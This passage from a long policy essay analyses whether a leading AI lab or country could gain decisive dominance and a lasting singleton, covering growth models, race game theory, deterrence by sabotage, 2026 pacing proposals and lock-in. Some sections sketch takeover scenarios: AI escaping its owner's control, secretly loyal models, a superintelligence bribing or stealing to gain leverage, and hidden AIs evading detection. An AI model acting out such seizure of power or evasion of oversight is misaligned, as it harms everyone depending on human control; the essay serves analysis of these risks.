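| Half of world output | 100,000-fold | 1,400-fold |

The gains needed are 70 times smaller than for the 2014 project, but the table understates them in two ways. The laboratory spends much of its budget on chips and data centres that other companies make, so its own contribution to world output is less than $70 billion. Prices would also fall as the laboratory produced more. If customers spent a fixed amount on AI services, a 160-fold increase in supply would bring in no extra revenue.

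The budget could also keep growing. If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic quadrupled every year, it would pass $100 trillion about five years after August 2026. That is unlikely without explosive growth in the whole economy, and Anthropic warns investors that its growth will slow, possibly sharply.

### Whether a smaller share would be enough

One participant in the 2014 discussion replied that a project doesn't need half the world economy. A well-chosen fraction, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be more than enough. The project could also steal wealth faster than the world produced it. If a singleton only had to be able to halt harmful evolutionary competition, it might need even less power.

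Christiano answered that theft works only for someone who is better at it than the rest of the world. War requires large investments in people and equipment, and he thought AI looked better suited to production. So he thought others were much more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company was to steal the world's resources without serious repercussions. An AI might do well in an all-out conflict with the unprepared world of 2014, but he expected the world to have prepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible. He didn't think a singleton that could only restrain evolution would be very important.

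He took more seriously the possibility of a sudden change in what counts as valuable. If AI research capacity went from being a small part of the economy to being its most important resource, a company's share of the world's resources might jump from 0.01 per cent to 90 per cent. He added that the change would have to be both fast and unexpected, because otherwise others would buy up the resource first.

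Part of this answer is now out of date. With a $70 billion budget, a 1,000-fold gain would bring a laboratory's output to $70 trillion, far more than the world's militaries cost. Computing power is also much more concentrated than economic output. But a laboratory would now find it harder to take others by surprise, since Anthropic's planned share sale would value it at roughly $1 trillion and the largest technology companies have spent years buying chips. Christiano's point about confiscation doesn't depend on the size of the budget.

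### How one country could outgrow the others

A country is better placed than a company, because it starts with more and has an army to protect its property. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay by Davidson, examines whether the country that leads in AI could dominate through growth alone. Once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. Growth might then speed up with size, as in this formula:

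Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − cY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's initial output, t is time and c is a constant. Suppose one country starts with 60 per cent of world output, while the rest trade freely and grow as a single economy. The leader has 90 per cent of world output once it has grown 16-fold, and 99 per cent once it has grown 196-fold. By then the others have almost tripled their output, but they produce only 1 per cent of the total.

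A country that starts with less than half of world output can't do this if the others trade with one another. The United States has about a quarter, so the rest of the world would outgrow it. Davidson thinks the United States could get above half by leading in AI, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already exceed half.

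Like other coalitions, a bloc of allies could split. If 51 of 100 equal members outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow their 25 partners. Members who foresee this may prefer not to start. Davidson replies that a common ideology could hold the bloc together, and that a single country has a government to stop part of it from breaking away.

The formula makes growth respond very strongly to size. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, allows for weaker feedback. It models two blocs and the gaps between them in technology, AI use and hardware. Better technology leads a bloc to use more AI, and the experience of using AI improves the technology. If AI also speeds up its own improvement, the technology gap can grow by itself. Otherwise, each gap fades when left alone. In that case, if hardware is plentiful, the gaps widen only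 when the product of the two feedback strengths exceeds the product of the two fading rates. In one example, the feedbacks are 0.9 each and the gaps fade at 0.2 a year, so the products are 0.81 and 0.04 and the gaps widen. In another, the feedbacks are weak, the products are 0.005 and 0.0625, and the follower catches up.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain quantity evenly from a deliberately wide range. Depending on how long the initial lead lasted and how quickly investment responded, 20 to 24 per cent of runs ended in convergence, and 39 to 62 per cent reached a hundredfold gap in income within twenty years. Of the runs that reached this gap, 96 per cent included AI that directly sped up its own improvement. Nearly all the others relied on a bloc reinvesting its extra income in hardware. Because of how the quantities were drawn, these percentages are not forecasts, but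 they suggest that extreme economic dominance is much harder to reach without recursive self-improvement.

### Where trade spreads the gains

Trade makes a single winner less likely when other countries own things the leader needs. In Forethought's example, American AI teaches German workers how to build robots in German factories. If several American companies compete to supply the AI, German firms may keep most of the profit, and the German government can tax it. The robots are also in Germany, where they can build more robots. A sole supplier of AI could charge a monopoly price and take most of the gain, though the factories would still be in Germany.

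Countries that have little to sell except labour are in a weaker position. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* uses a standard model in which machines do a fraction f of all tasks and people do the rest:

Y = (K / f)ᶠ × (L / (1 − f))¹⁻ᶠ

In a competitive market, if capital's share of output rises from 40 to 90 per cent, workers' share falls from 60 to 10 per cent. Workers still gain in absolute terms if output grows more than sixfold, but the owners of the machines gain far more.

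Coefficient Giving points out that a country that adopts AI late also falls behind in relative terms once the leader's growth accelerates. If a country is ten years behind, the leader is 1.2 times as rich when growth is 2 per cent a year, and 6.2 times as rich when it is 20 per cent.

Copying could close the gap, and Davidson considers this the strongest objection to his own argument. To outgrow the world, the United States would have to stop its companies from making many profitable exports. But the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) lists technology exports among the means to American dominance in AI. Exports could bring customers and influence, but they would also give foreign engineers products to study.

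In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Kokotajlo extended his earlier argument about leaks to products. He argued that people would still need months to reverse-engineer and imitate a product, which would be long out of date by then. Davidson replied that the imitators would also have AI. Kokotajlo agreed for countries with comparable AI, but thought an AI six months behind might do research about a hundred times more slowly.

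Davidson conceded that Germany might then fail to keep up at first, but he expected improvements in software to level off, after which Germany could get nearly equal AI. If factories and robots still had years of growth ahead, Germany could catch up. Kokotajlo expected the leader to have more than half of the useful industry by then. They disagree mainly about how fast machines could build more machines, which no one has yet been able to measure.

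### A company that builds its own economy

Kokotajlo thinks a company could follow the same route. It would sell drugs, software, films and advice, and use the money to buy raw materials and labour. It would use these to build robots and factories that could eventually reproduce without outside help. After that it wouldn't need to sell anything, and the people it had paid could buy very little with their money, because the company would keep its best technology for itself.

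In Forethought's numerical example of a version of this plan, a company has somehow acquired $1 trillion of productive capital, while the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. If the company had nine months before rivals matched its AI, it could overtake the rest by doubling its capital every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that capital would double once a year just after AI matches human ability, and at that rate overtaking the rest would take almost nine years. He later thought faster doubling was more plausible if AI had first become far more capable than people.

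Ehsan calculates that Anthropic's share sale would raise about $64 billion at the top of its price range. If the company spent all of it on such machines, it would need between twelve and thirteen doublings, or about a year at one doubling a month. These calculations hold everyone else's capital at $400 trillion, which is fair for a few months of exclusive control over superintelligence, but not for a decade in which others could buy or build similar machines.

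The company would also need help from businesses with something scarce to sell. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that are essential for printing the most advanced chips, and no one else can yet match them. Davidson suggested that ASML could hold out for a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the runner-up. Kokotajlo replied that a superintelligence could buy ASML, hire away its staff, bribe its directors or steal its data. Bribery and theft are not trade, and a company that used them would give governments a reason to act.

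### Why wealth alone would not be enough

Governments could end the plan much earlier, for example by cutting off the company's electricity or taking over its data centres. Even a company that produced half of the world's output would not be a singleton if a government could still do this. Sytsma also stresses that economic dominance doesn't by itself let a leader compel anyone. A reader of Cotra's essay on whether a company could overpower nations thought AI companies were much more likely to be fully or partly nationalised than to rule.

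Cotra's argument explains how a company might escape this. As AI makes fraud, hacking and drone attacks easier, people will need AI to protect themselves, much as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. If one company's AI becomes far better than all others, no other AI will be good enough, and the police and the army would rely on a single supplier. If that supplier's AI were Claude, for example, the public might have to trust Claude for protection against Claude itself. If the company had secretly trained its AI to be loyal to its chief executive, Cotra writes, the government would in effect be staffed by foreign double agents.

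Dependence on the company's AI would protect the company only if the AI stopped working, or worked badly, for whoever took it over. A government that could seize the model and run it on the same computers would lose little by doing so. Cotra's proposal to train AI systems to obey the law rather than the company would therefore make confiscation easier, if outside inspectors could check for secret loyalties. Confiscation would give the government the same monopoly, however, so the danger of one party ruling alone would remain.

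Cotra describes another way out, in which the company keeps its best AI to itself and has it design weapons that threaten the American military. That may well work, but it amounts to conquest.

A country that outgrew the world would have less to fear from confiscation, since it would have its own army and perhaps nuclear weapons. But other nuclear powers' weapons would let them refuse its orders even with 1 per cent of world output, unless it used its wealth to acquire a means of disarming them. Kokotajlo thinks a small country with a large enough lead could outgrow everyone else, assuming nobody attacks or blockades it. He adds that it would eventually have to turn its economic advantage into control of territory or resources in space, or the others would catch up.

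## How rivals act when they expect a single winner

The first-mover assumption can change what states and companies do even if it is false. If they expect the winner to take everything, they have reason to hurry, hide their work or attack the leader, which is why Hanson called such races self-fulfilling. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which players discussed an AI crisis with a simulated National Security Advisor. Players who believed in a first-mover advantage urged more aggressive responses. This doesn't prove that the belief made them aggressive, since people who already favour tough policies may be more likely to believe in such an advantage.

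In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why the United States and China are speeding up AI development while admitting that it could cause a catastrophe. Under standard investment theory, investors should wait when the outcome is very uncertain. Tan explains the two governments' behaviour by modelling the contest as one in which each side fears that the other will move first.

### Why a race may defeat itself

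*The Manhattan Trap* argues from the assumptions of those who want the United States to race to superintelligence. They assume that the first state to have it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. They might decide that a limited attack on data centres or chip factories was less dangerous than letting the project finish.

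Secrecy doesn't solve the problem. Rivals keep up if their spies can steal the leader's work, but if they can't, an attack may be the only way left to stop the leader. The United States could avoid this danger if its rivals hadn't noticed what superintelligence means, but then it would have nobody to race. It could try to hide the project, but energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably give it away. Or its rivals might hold off attacking because they thought they could win the race, but in a race that close the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

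Winning would also be dangerous. An AI that could defeat every army could also defeat its owner's if it escaped control. It would have to improve very fast to give one state such an advantage, which leaves little time to develop ways to control it. If its owner did control it, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own government.

*The Manhattan Trap* concludes that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if the other does. In its example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. (The paper's table, read in the usual order, swaps these last two payoffs, but only this version fits its text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that the other will, so even very imperfect inspections could be enough.

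This result assumes that a state gains little by winning alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that the other would not race before holding back itself. If it were worth more than 10, each would do better to race whatever the other did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. The paper uses a low number because a race could end in war, loss of control or a coup. Someone who thinks those dangers are small can accept the rest of the argument and still want to race.

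Inspections also have to prove that a state is keeping an agreement without exposing its other military secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that this should be feasible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres and would look different from civilian AI. Such a difference seems less likely now, because companies sell the public the same AI systems that do a growing share of AI research.

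### Threatening to sabotage the leader

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the danger of attack as a deterrent. Under what they call "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, which they could do by hacking it or, in the extreme case, bombing its data centres. Rivals would have a reason to act even if they doubted that the bid would succeed, because a state that lost control of its AI would endanger everyone. One capable rival could carry out the threat, so MAIM doesn't need the kind of coalition that rival AIs would have to form against a stronger one.

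Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, describe MAIM as an analogue of nuclear mutually assured destruction. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but a state practising MAIM must strike first, relying on its own judgement of what a rival's project will become. Advocates of preventive war during the American nuclear monopoly faced a similar choice.

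*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, objects that such a threat is not credible. A state that bombed data centres in a nuclear-armed country might start a war far worse than losing the race. Hacking would be less risky, but it might only delay the project, and it would deter nobody if the victim mistook it for an ordinary failure.

The essay also questions whether states would have good enough intelligence about one another's projects. Suppose that one project in twenty is a real bid for dominance, and that a state's spies detect 80 per cent of real bids but raise a false alarm about 10 per cent of harmless projects. Only about 30 per cent of their alarms would then be correct, so a state that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking a harmless project.

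Even a state with perfect intelligence about its rival would still have to decide when to strike. If a bid for dominance is gradual, like the growth in Claude's share of Anthropic's research, no single step would obviously justify an attack. Each side might also draw the line in a different place, which is one reason to think the essay is right that MAIM would make relations between great powers less stable.

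Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this, because they think MAIM already describes the situation AI powers are in. If rivals have a motive for sabotage whether or not any government announces a doctrine, discussing the rules in advance may be safer than improvising them in a crisis. Uncertainty about the exact threshold can also deter, since a cautious state will stay well clear of it. However, neither point gives states better intelligence about their rivals' AI projects.

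The RAND essay instead proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience. It argues that the expectation of a lasting first-mover advantage drives a dangerous race, and recommends that the United States prepare to withstand AI-enabled attacks however the technology develops. If such preparations worked, a rival would gain less by finishing first.

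### When two states would choose to pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing makes a state faster, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of what it has built. A state that pauses and still wins does not face this risk.

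A safe victory is worth 1. A safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing, and if W is 0, coming second is as good as winning. A catastrophe costs both states C, which can be greater than 1. If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is the capability gap and σ is technological uncertainty. With no gap, P is one half. The larger σ is, the less a given gap matters.

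Let p be a state's own chance of winning when both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, it does at least as well by pausing too when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − p) − 1

If its rival races, the cost of catastrophe usually has to be much higher before pausing is worthwhile:

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × (1 − p) − 1

The next table applies these formulas to two equal states when σ is 0.1.

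| Value of coming second (1 − W) | Both race if C is | Outcome depends on trust if C is | Both pause if C is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | Above 8.86 |
| 0.3 | Below 0.81 | 0.81 to 5.91 | Above 5.91 |
| 0.5 | Below 0.29 | 0.29 to 3.93 | Above 3.93 |
| 0.8 | Never | 0 to 0.97 | Above 0.97 |

Roussel and colleagues call the situation "Preemption" when both rivals race, "Trust" when each will pause only if it expects the other to, and "Safe Harmony" when both pause. If the loser gets nothing, a mutual pause is possible only when a catastrophe would be at least 1.59 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If second place is worth half as much as first, that threshold falls to 0.29.

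Their remaining world, "Subversion", requires a large gap between the leader and the laggard. Suppose the leader has a 95 per cent chance of winning if both states race. If it pauses while the laggard races, it still has an 81 per cent chance and avoids the risk of a careless victory, so it should pause. But the laggard can raise its own chance from 5 to 19 per cent by racing against a leader that pauses. If the loser gets nothing, the laggard will race unless C is above 3.92. If second place is worth 0.5, that threshold falls to 1.46. A leader that wants to slow down safely therefore has a reason to make losing less bad for the laggard.

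Greater uncertainty also favours pausing. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds in the first row of the table from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.76 and 2.16. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how much luck matters, although they interpret it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. A mutual pause also ends with one state winning safely, so the results support slow, careful development by both sides more than a permanent ban.

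The paper argues that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. It cites open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern but doesn't separate how bad people think a catastrophe would be from how likely they think it is, whereas the model fixes the likelihood at 15 per cent. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that competition still dominates geopolitics.

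Root (2026) also finds, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation. However, Roussel and colleagues expect adding states would make a pause harder to sustain.

### Competition among companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race among companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. In the model, if the same total resources are spread across more companies, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

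When enough companies are competing, they keep racing even though each would expect to lose by achieving AGI. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be safe, in which case the winner gains 100, or catastrophic, in which case every company loses 150. The winner loses 25 on average. But a company that quits loses 75 on average, because another company will still build AGI. If ten equal companies race, each has a one-in-ten chance of winning, so a company that stays in loses only 70 on average. Dziuda makes the same argument in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago account of the research. She says a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

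In the model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk also depends on the number of companies. They can make AGI safer when there are few companies, because each can do more safety work as well as move faster, but they increase the risk when there are many. A company that credibly commits to moving slowly can lead its competitors to slow down as well. Mergers can also help in some circumstances, though having fewer companies would bring the world closer to a single winner.

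*Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), an earlier paper that one of the three economists worked on, models a contest that becomes less reckless as more players join. So the claim that competition makes AI more dangerous depends on how a model represents the contest, and policymakers shouldn't treat it as settled.

### Planning without knowing how large the prize is

RAND's 2026 paper *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence* treats the first-mover assumption as an open question. According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 473*, it compares seven strategies, including American dominance, joint development with China and a worldwide halt. In the most extreme, the United States would build isolated, hardened settlements so that some people might survive if everything else failed.

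The choice among these strategies depends on five uncertainties: how close dangerous AI is, whether people can coexist with advanced AI, whether countries can agree on restraint, whether technology controls can suppress rival programmes, and whether anyone can gain a decisive strategic advantage. Acting alone might be sensible if the United States could gain such an advantage and keep it, but if nobody can gain one, no country will be able to dictate terms to the rest.

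RAND recommends a strategy it calls "Freedom of Action", in which the United States spends money now on safety research, monitoring, stronger security institutions and emergency plans so that it can change course later. Clark thinks current American policy looks more like RAND's "Acceleration" strategy, which relies on markets and competition to produce safety as a by-product.

Keeping options open makes sense when nobody knows how much the winner would gain. But one of those options is dominance, and China can't easily tell whether the United States is preparing to dominate or only to protect itself. If Chinese leaders assume the United States wants dominance, American preparations could start the race that RAND hopes to leave optional.

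### The 2026 debate on pacing

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that now has 1,386 signatures. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories write that competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

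In September, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. But he also thinks that refusing to build AI would leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers, so he wants the leading companies to slow down without letting such a power overtake them.

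*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation in November. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. According to Parekh, the speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

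How long the United States could keep this up depends on its lead. If it were six months ahead of China and lost a day of lead for every day it waited, three waits of 60 days or two of 90 would use up the lead. It would actually lose less than that, because researchers could keep working with older models. China's progress would also slow if Chinese companies rely on copying American ones.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger without demonstrating it. He asks how a marginally better model would turn into military domination, and why factories, energy, alliances and logistics would no longer matter. If AI did become powerful enough to make them irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. *The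 Manhattan Trap* also links a decisive advantage to the risk of losing control.

Several policy researchers share Bauschard's doubts about what the winner would gain. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, from Georgetown University's CSET, warns that without a plan to turn better AI into economic, social or military benefits, winning the AI race guarantees none of them. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* compares the contest to a marathon in which countries spread AI through their economies, rather than a sprint to build AGI first. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether winning would allow a country to dominate the losers completely. None of the three rules out a sudden leap that would make arriving first decisive.

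The AI Futures Project, whose members include Kokotajlo, takes the prize seriously but thinks Amodei's plan is too weak. Its forecasters estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States would probably need an international agreement.

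Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as he could without losing the race. He and Amodei disagree about how much time safety requires, but both think the United States must not lose to China.

*AI 2040*, a longer plan from the same group, the AI Futures Project, tries to remove the lead altogether. In the plan, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Countries also deliberately make their computing power vulnerable to one another, which the plan calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Under MAIM, each state would have to guess whether a rival's secret project was a bid for dominance. Public research would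 make such a bid easier to see, though it would not reveal a project that a government kept hidden.

### When second place is survivable

The case for racing in *The Manhattan Trap* depends entirely on the winner gaining a decisive advantage. If a country could finish second and keep its independence, it would have much less reason to race or to attack whoever was ahead. The risk of losing control of an AI would remain, because the AI could do enormous damage without being able to defeat every army.

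MAIM also becomes less credible as the stakes of the race fall. Suppose a state is otherwise certain to lose, sabotage has an even chance of preventing its defeat, and the risk of war adds an expected harm of 30. If defeat would do 100 units of harm, sabotage prevents 50 on average, so the state should attack. If defeat would do only 40, sabotage prevents 20, so the state should do nothing. The leader then has less reason to fear sabotage, even if it is building its AI carelessly.

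In the Chicago model, companies cut back on safety because they believe being first is enormously valuable. If the ten companies in the example shared the 100 equally no matter who finished first, none would gain by being faster, but all would still suffer from a catastrophe, so each would have good reason to spend more on safety.

The model by Roussel and colleagues shows the effect most clearly, but it treats the winner's advantage (W) and the harm from a catastrophe (C) as independent. In reality, a less powerful AI might give the winner a smaller advantage and also do less harm if it escaped control. Suppose that C always equals W. Two equal states with σ at 0.1 will race if both values are 1, but a mutual pause becomes stable once both fall below 0.63. Pausing gets easier even though a catastrophe would be less severe, because a careless winner also risks losing the benefits of winning.

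Governments can influence how much second place is worth. A leader could promise to share the benefits of superintelligence, but the commitment problem would make the promise hard to believe. Submarines the leader can't find, software it can't break into and computing power it doesn't control would protect a laggard without such promises. But these protections would have to work against a superintelligence, and the laggard would have to believe they did before it gave up the race.

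## Whether a singleton would last

The first superintelligence could take over the world and later lose control of it. It would need its advantage over rivals only until it had defeated them, but to rule permanently it would have to survive every later rebellion, accident and mistake.

A singleton can also survive the fall of its ruler. After a successful coup, someone else runs the same world government. And a ruler can keep its position for centuries while its goals change completely. Under Bostrom's definition, a singleton ends only when it can no longer prevent threats to its supremacy, for example because it has split into independent states.

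### The case for permanence

Bostrom thinks security technologies such as surveillance and mind control might make a singleton permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how AI could do the same. The philosopher William MacAskill summarises the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

Suppose one power already dominates the world and wants to enforce a constitution indefinitely. It trains an AI whose goal is to enforce that constitution, and gives it authority over the army and the police, which by then consist of AIs and robots. It stores copies of the AI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all. As later AIs learn and change, the power reloads the original AI to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what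 the American constitution means.

Such a government would escape many of the usual causes of political change. Digital rulers don't age, and they could fill every important post with copies of themselves. They could also design their subjects to approve of them, so they wouldn't need surveillance. No foreign state could invade, compete or set a tempting example. Eventually there might be no major technologies left to invent, which would end the upheavals that new technologies cause. MacAskill answers the objection that nothing in politics has ever lasted by pointing out that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot.

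Copying gives very strong protection against accidents. If ten storage sites each have a 1 per cent chance of destruction in a given year, and the accidents are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is one in 10²⁰. But copying preserves mistakes as well as goals. If the original AI misunderstands its constitution, every copy will too, and reloading the original can't reveal the error. The original may also be a poor judge of successors that are far more capable than it is.

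Holden Karnofsky argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might make societies stable for billions of years. He later listed this claim among the weakest parts of his argument in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, and called his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, object that *AGI and Lock-in* starts with an institution that has uncontested military and economic dominance, which no institution has ever had. They think the important question is how such an institution could arise, and they see no obvious way in liberal democracies, where groups with different values have little reason to agree to a permanent concentration of power. Their objection is to the claim that someone will win, and it leaves open how long a winner would last. It also applies mainly to a singleton that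 people create by agreement, since an AI that disabled all its rivals, as in the model Goldstein developed with Kirk-Giannini, wouldn't need anyone's consent.

### How low the risk would have to be

If a singleton has the same chance of collapse, h, every year, its chance of lasting T years is

(1 − h)ᵀ

Even a small yearly risk adds up over long periods.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
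|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically none |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

For a singleton to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk of ending must be about one in ten million. For the same chance of lasting a billion years, the risk must be about one in ten billion.

Nobody knows what the yearly risk of a singleton collapsing would be, and averaging the possibilities gives a misleading answer. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or one in ten million. The average is about 0.5 per cent, which would make survival for a million years practically impossible. But the chance of surviving that long is about 45 per cent, because there is an even chance that the risk is the lower one, in which case survival is about 90 per cent likely. So people who think a singleton would probably collapse quickly should still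 give some weight to its lasting almost indefinitely.

The risk could also decrease over time. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for ten years and uses them to secure the next twenty, then uses those to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each of these periods. It then has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or more than 10,000 years. If the risk were instead 10 per cent in every decade, it would have the same chance of lasting one century.

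Making each period twice as long as the last still does not make the government permanent. Its chance of survival falls to 17 per cent after 1.3 million years and 6 per cent after 1.3 billion, and keeps falling towards zero. To last for ever, the government must also reduce the risk in each period. If it halves the risk every time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, it has an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

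### Uncorrected errors and hidden AIs

A ruler without competitors can make mistakes for a very long time before anything stops it. Robin Hanson writes in *Beware Competent World Govt* (Overcoming Bias) that a world government of any existing type probably wouldn't last long, because such governments seem to become less competent or accountable as they grow. He worries more about futarchy, his proposal for a government that uses betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve agreed goals. A world futarchy with the goal of preserving itself while pleasing its residents might suppress rivals very effectively while its comfortable population moved gradually towards extinction.

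A singleton could build in ways to correct its errors. Goldstein and Salib point out that voters can remove a government when things are going badly without knowing which policy would be best. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might maintain a variety of societies within it. But both remedies give some people independence that they could use to challenge the singleton, so the design that best prevents rebellion may also be the least able to detect mistakes.

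AIs that the singleton doesn't know about are another danger. Somebody might hide one before the takeover, and it could go undetected for thousands of years. The singleton wouldn't have to find every such AI if it kept them all from becoming powerful, perhaps by controlling the supply of computing power.

Suppose a hidden AI starts with a billionth of the singleton's resources. To catch up, it must double its resources thirty times, even if the singleton doesn't grow. If the singleton has a 50 per cent chance of detecting it during each doubling, the hidden AI has about a one-in-a-billion chance of catching up unnoticed. If the chance of detection per doubling is only 10 per cent, the hidden AI succeeds 4 per cent of the time, and at least one of a hundred independent attempts will almost certainly succeed.

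A rebel might not need to catch up with the ruler if powerful weapons become cheap. Goldstein and Salib note that new technology could help a state detect a revolution but also let ordinary citizens threaten the state. They add that the AIs enforcing a ruler's orders may have their own goals and come into conflict with the ruler.

### Whether a singleton must break apart

The most sweeping case against permanence is Wolf Tivy's Palladium essay *God Hates Singletons*, which argues that taking over the world would be fatal to whoever did it. Tivy first argues that a successful ruler changes the world so much that the ruler's original values no longer fit it. His example is American liberty, which he says was a clearer idea in the eighteenth century than it is now, partly because it succeeded.

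A ruler of the whole world would also have to divide its work among many parts, whose practical interests would conflict even if they shared the same ultimate values. If it didn't know whether industrial or more organic technology would work better, it might have to build both on a large scale to find out. The two would compete for space and resources. According to Tivy, minds and states hold together mainly when they face outside resistance, and a singleton would face none. Its factions would fight one another for independence, and war would destroy any values that didn't help them win.

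Tivy supports his view with mathematical results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which suggest to him that no consistent system can fully model its own consequences. He adds that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, searched for twenty years without finding a design that would provably keep its goals and remain a single agent.

The argument about values is the easiest to answer, because a singleton can survive a change of values. A world government that gradually changed its understanding of liberty would still govern the world. Changing values are a much greater problem for anyone who wants to fix a particular set of goals forever, as in *AGI and Lock-in*. For example, whoever enforces a constitution might obey every word while the words stopped meaning anything useful.

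The mathematical argument proves less than Tivy suggests. Gödel's theorems limit what a formal system can prove about itself, but a ruler could be extremely reliable without being able to prove it. Tivy also counts Löb's theorem among the obstacles to cooperation between AIs that read each other's code, but the same theorem lets two proof-searching programs cooperate. Real AIs are much harder to analyse than these programs, so this doesn't solve the problem of keeping a singleton united, but the theorem doesn't make a solution impossible. The institute's failure is evidence that the problem is hard for people, but weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could achieve.

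The argument about factions is much stronger. The copies in Anthropic's experiment had no outside enemy and fought over their different tasks, though copies of a newer model usually reached a truce. Millidge expects less conflict inside a large AI partly because its parts could exchange information at terabytes per second, while humans speak about one word per second. Faster communication would prevent misunderstandings, but it wouldn't remove a real conflict over resources.

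With no foreign powers, a singleton's ruler would also lack a common enemy to unite people against, but rebels would have no foreign source of money, weapons or refuge. The American colonies, by contrast, had French help in their war of independence.

Tivy doesn't estimate how long a singleton would take to break apart. One that did so after ten thousand years would confirm his prediction, though it would have seemed permanent to nearly everyone who lived under it. After a breakup, one faction might also defeat the others and restore a single government. Tivy concedes that an AI that could keep its goals and stay unified would probably become a singleton.

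### Whether every balance of power ends in a singleton

Hoffman writes that "Multipolar situations can become singletons, but singletons are always stable." This seems to imply that a singleton will eventually form, because a world with several powers could become one in any year and could never become multipolar again.

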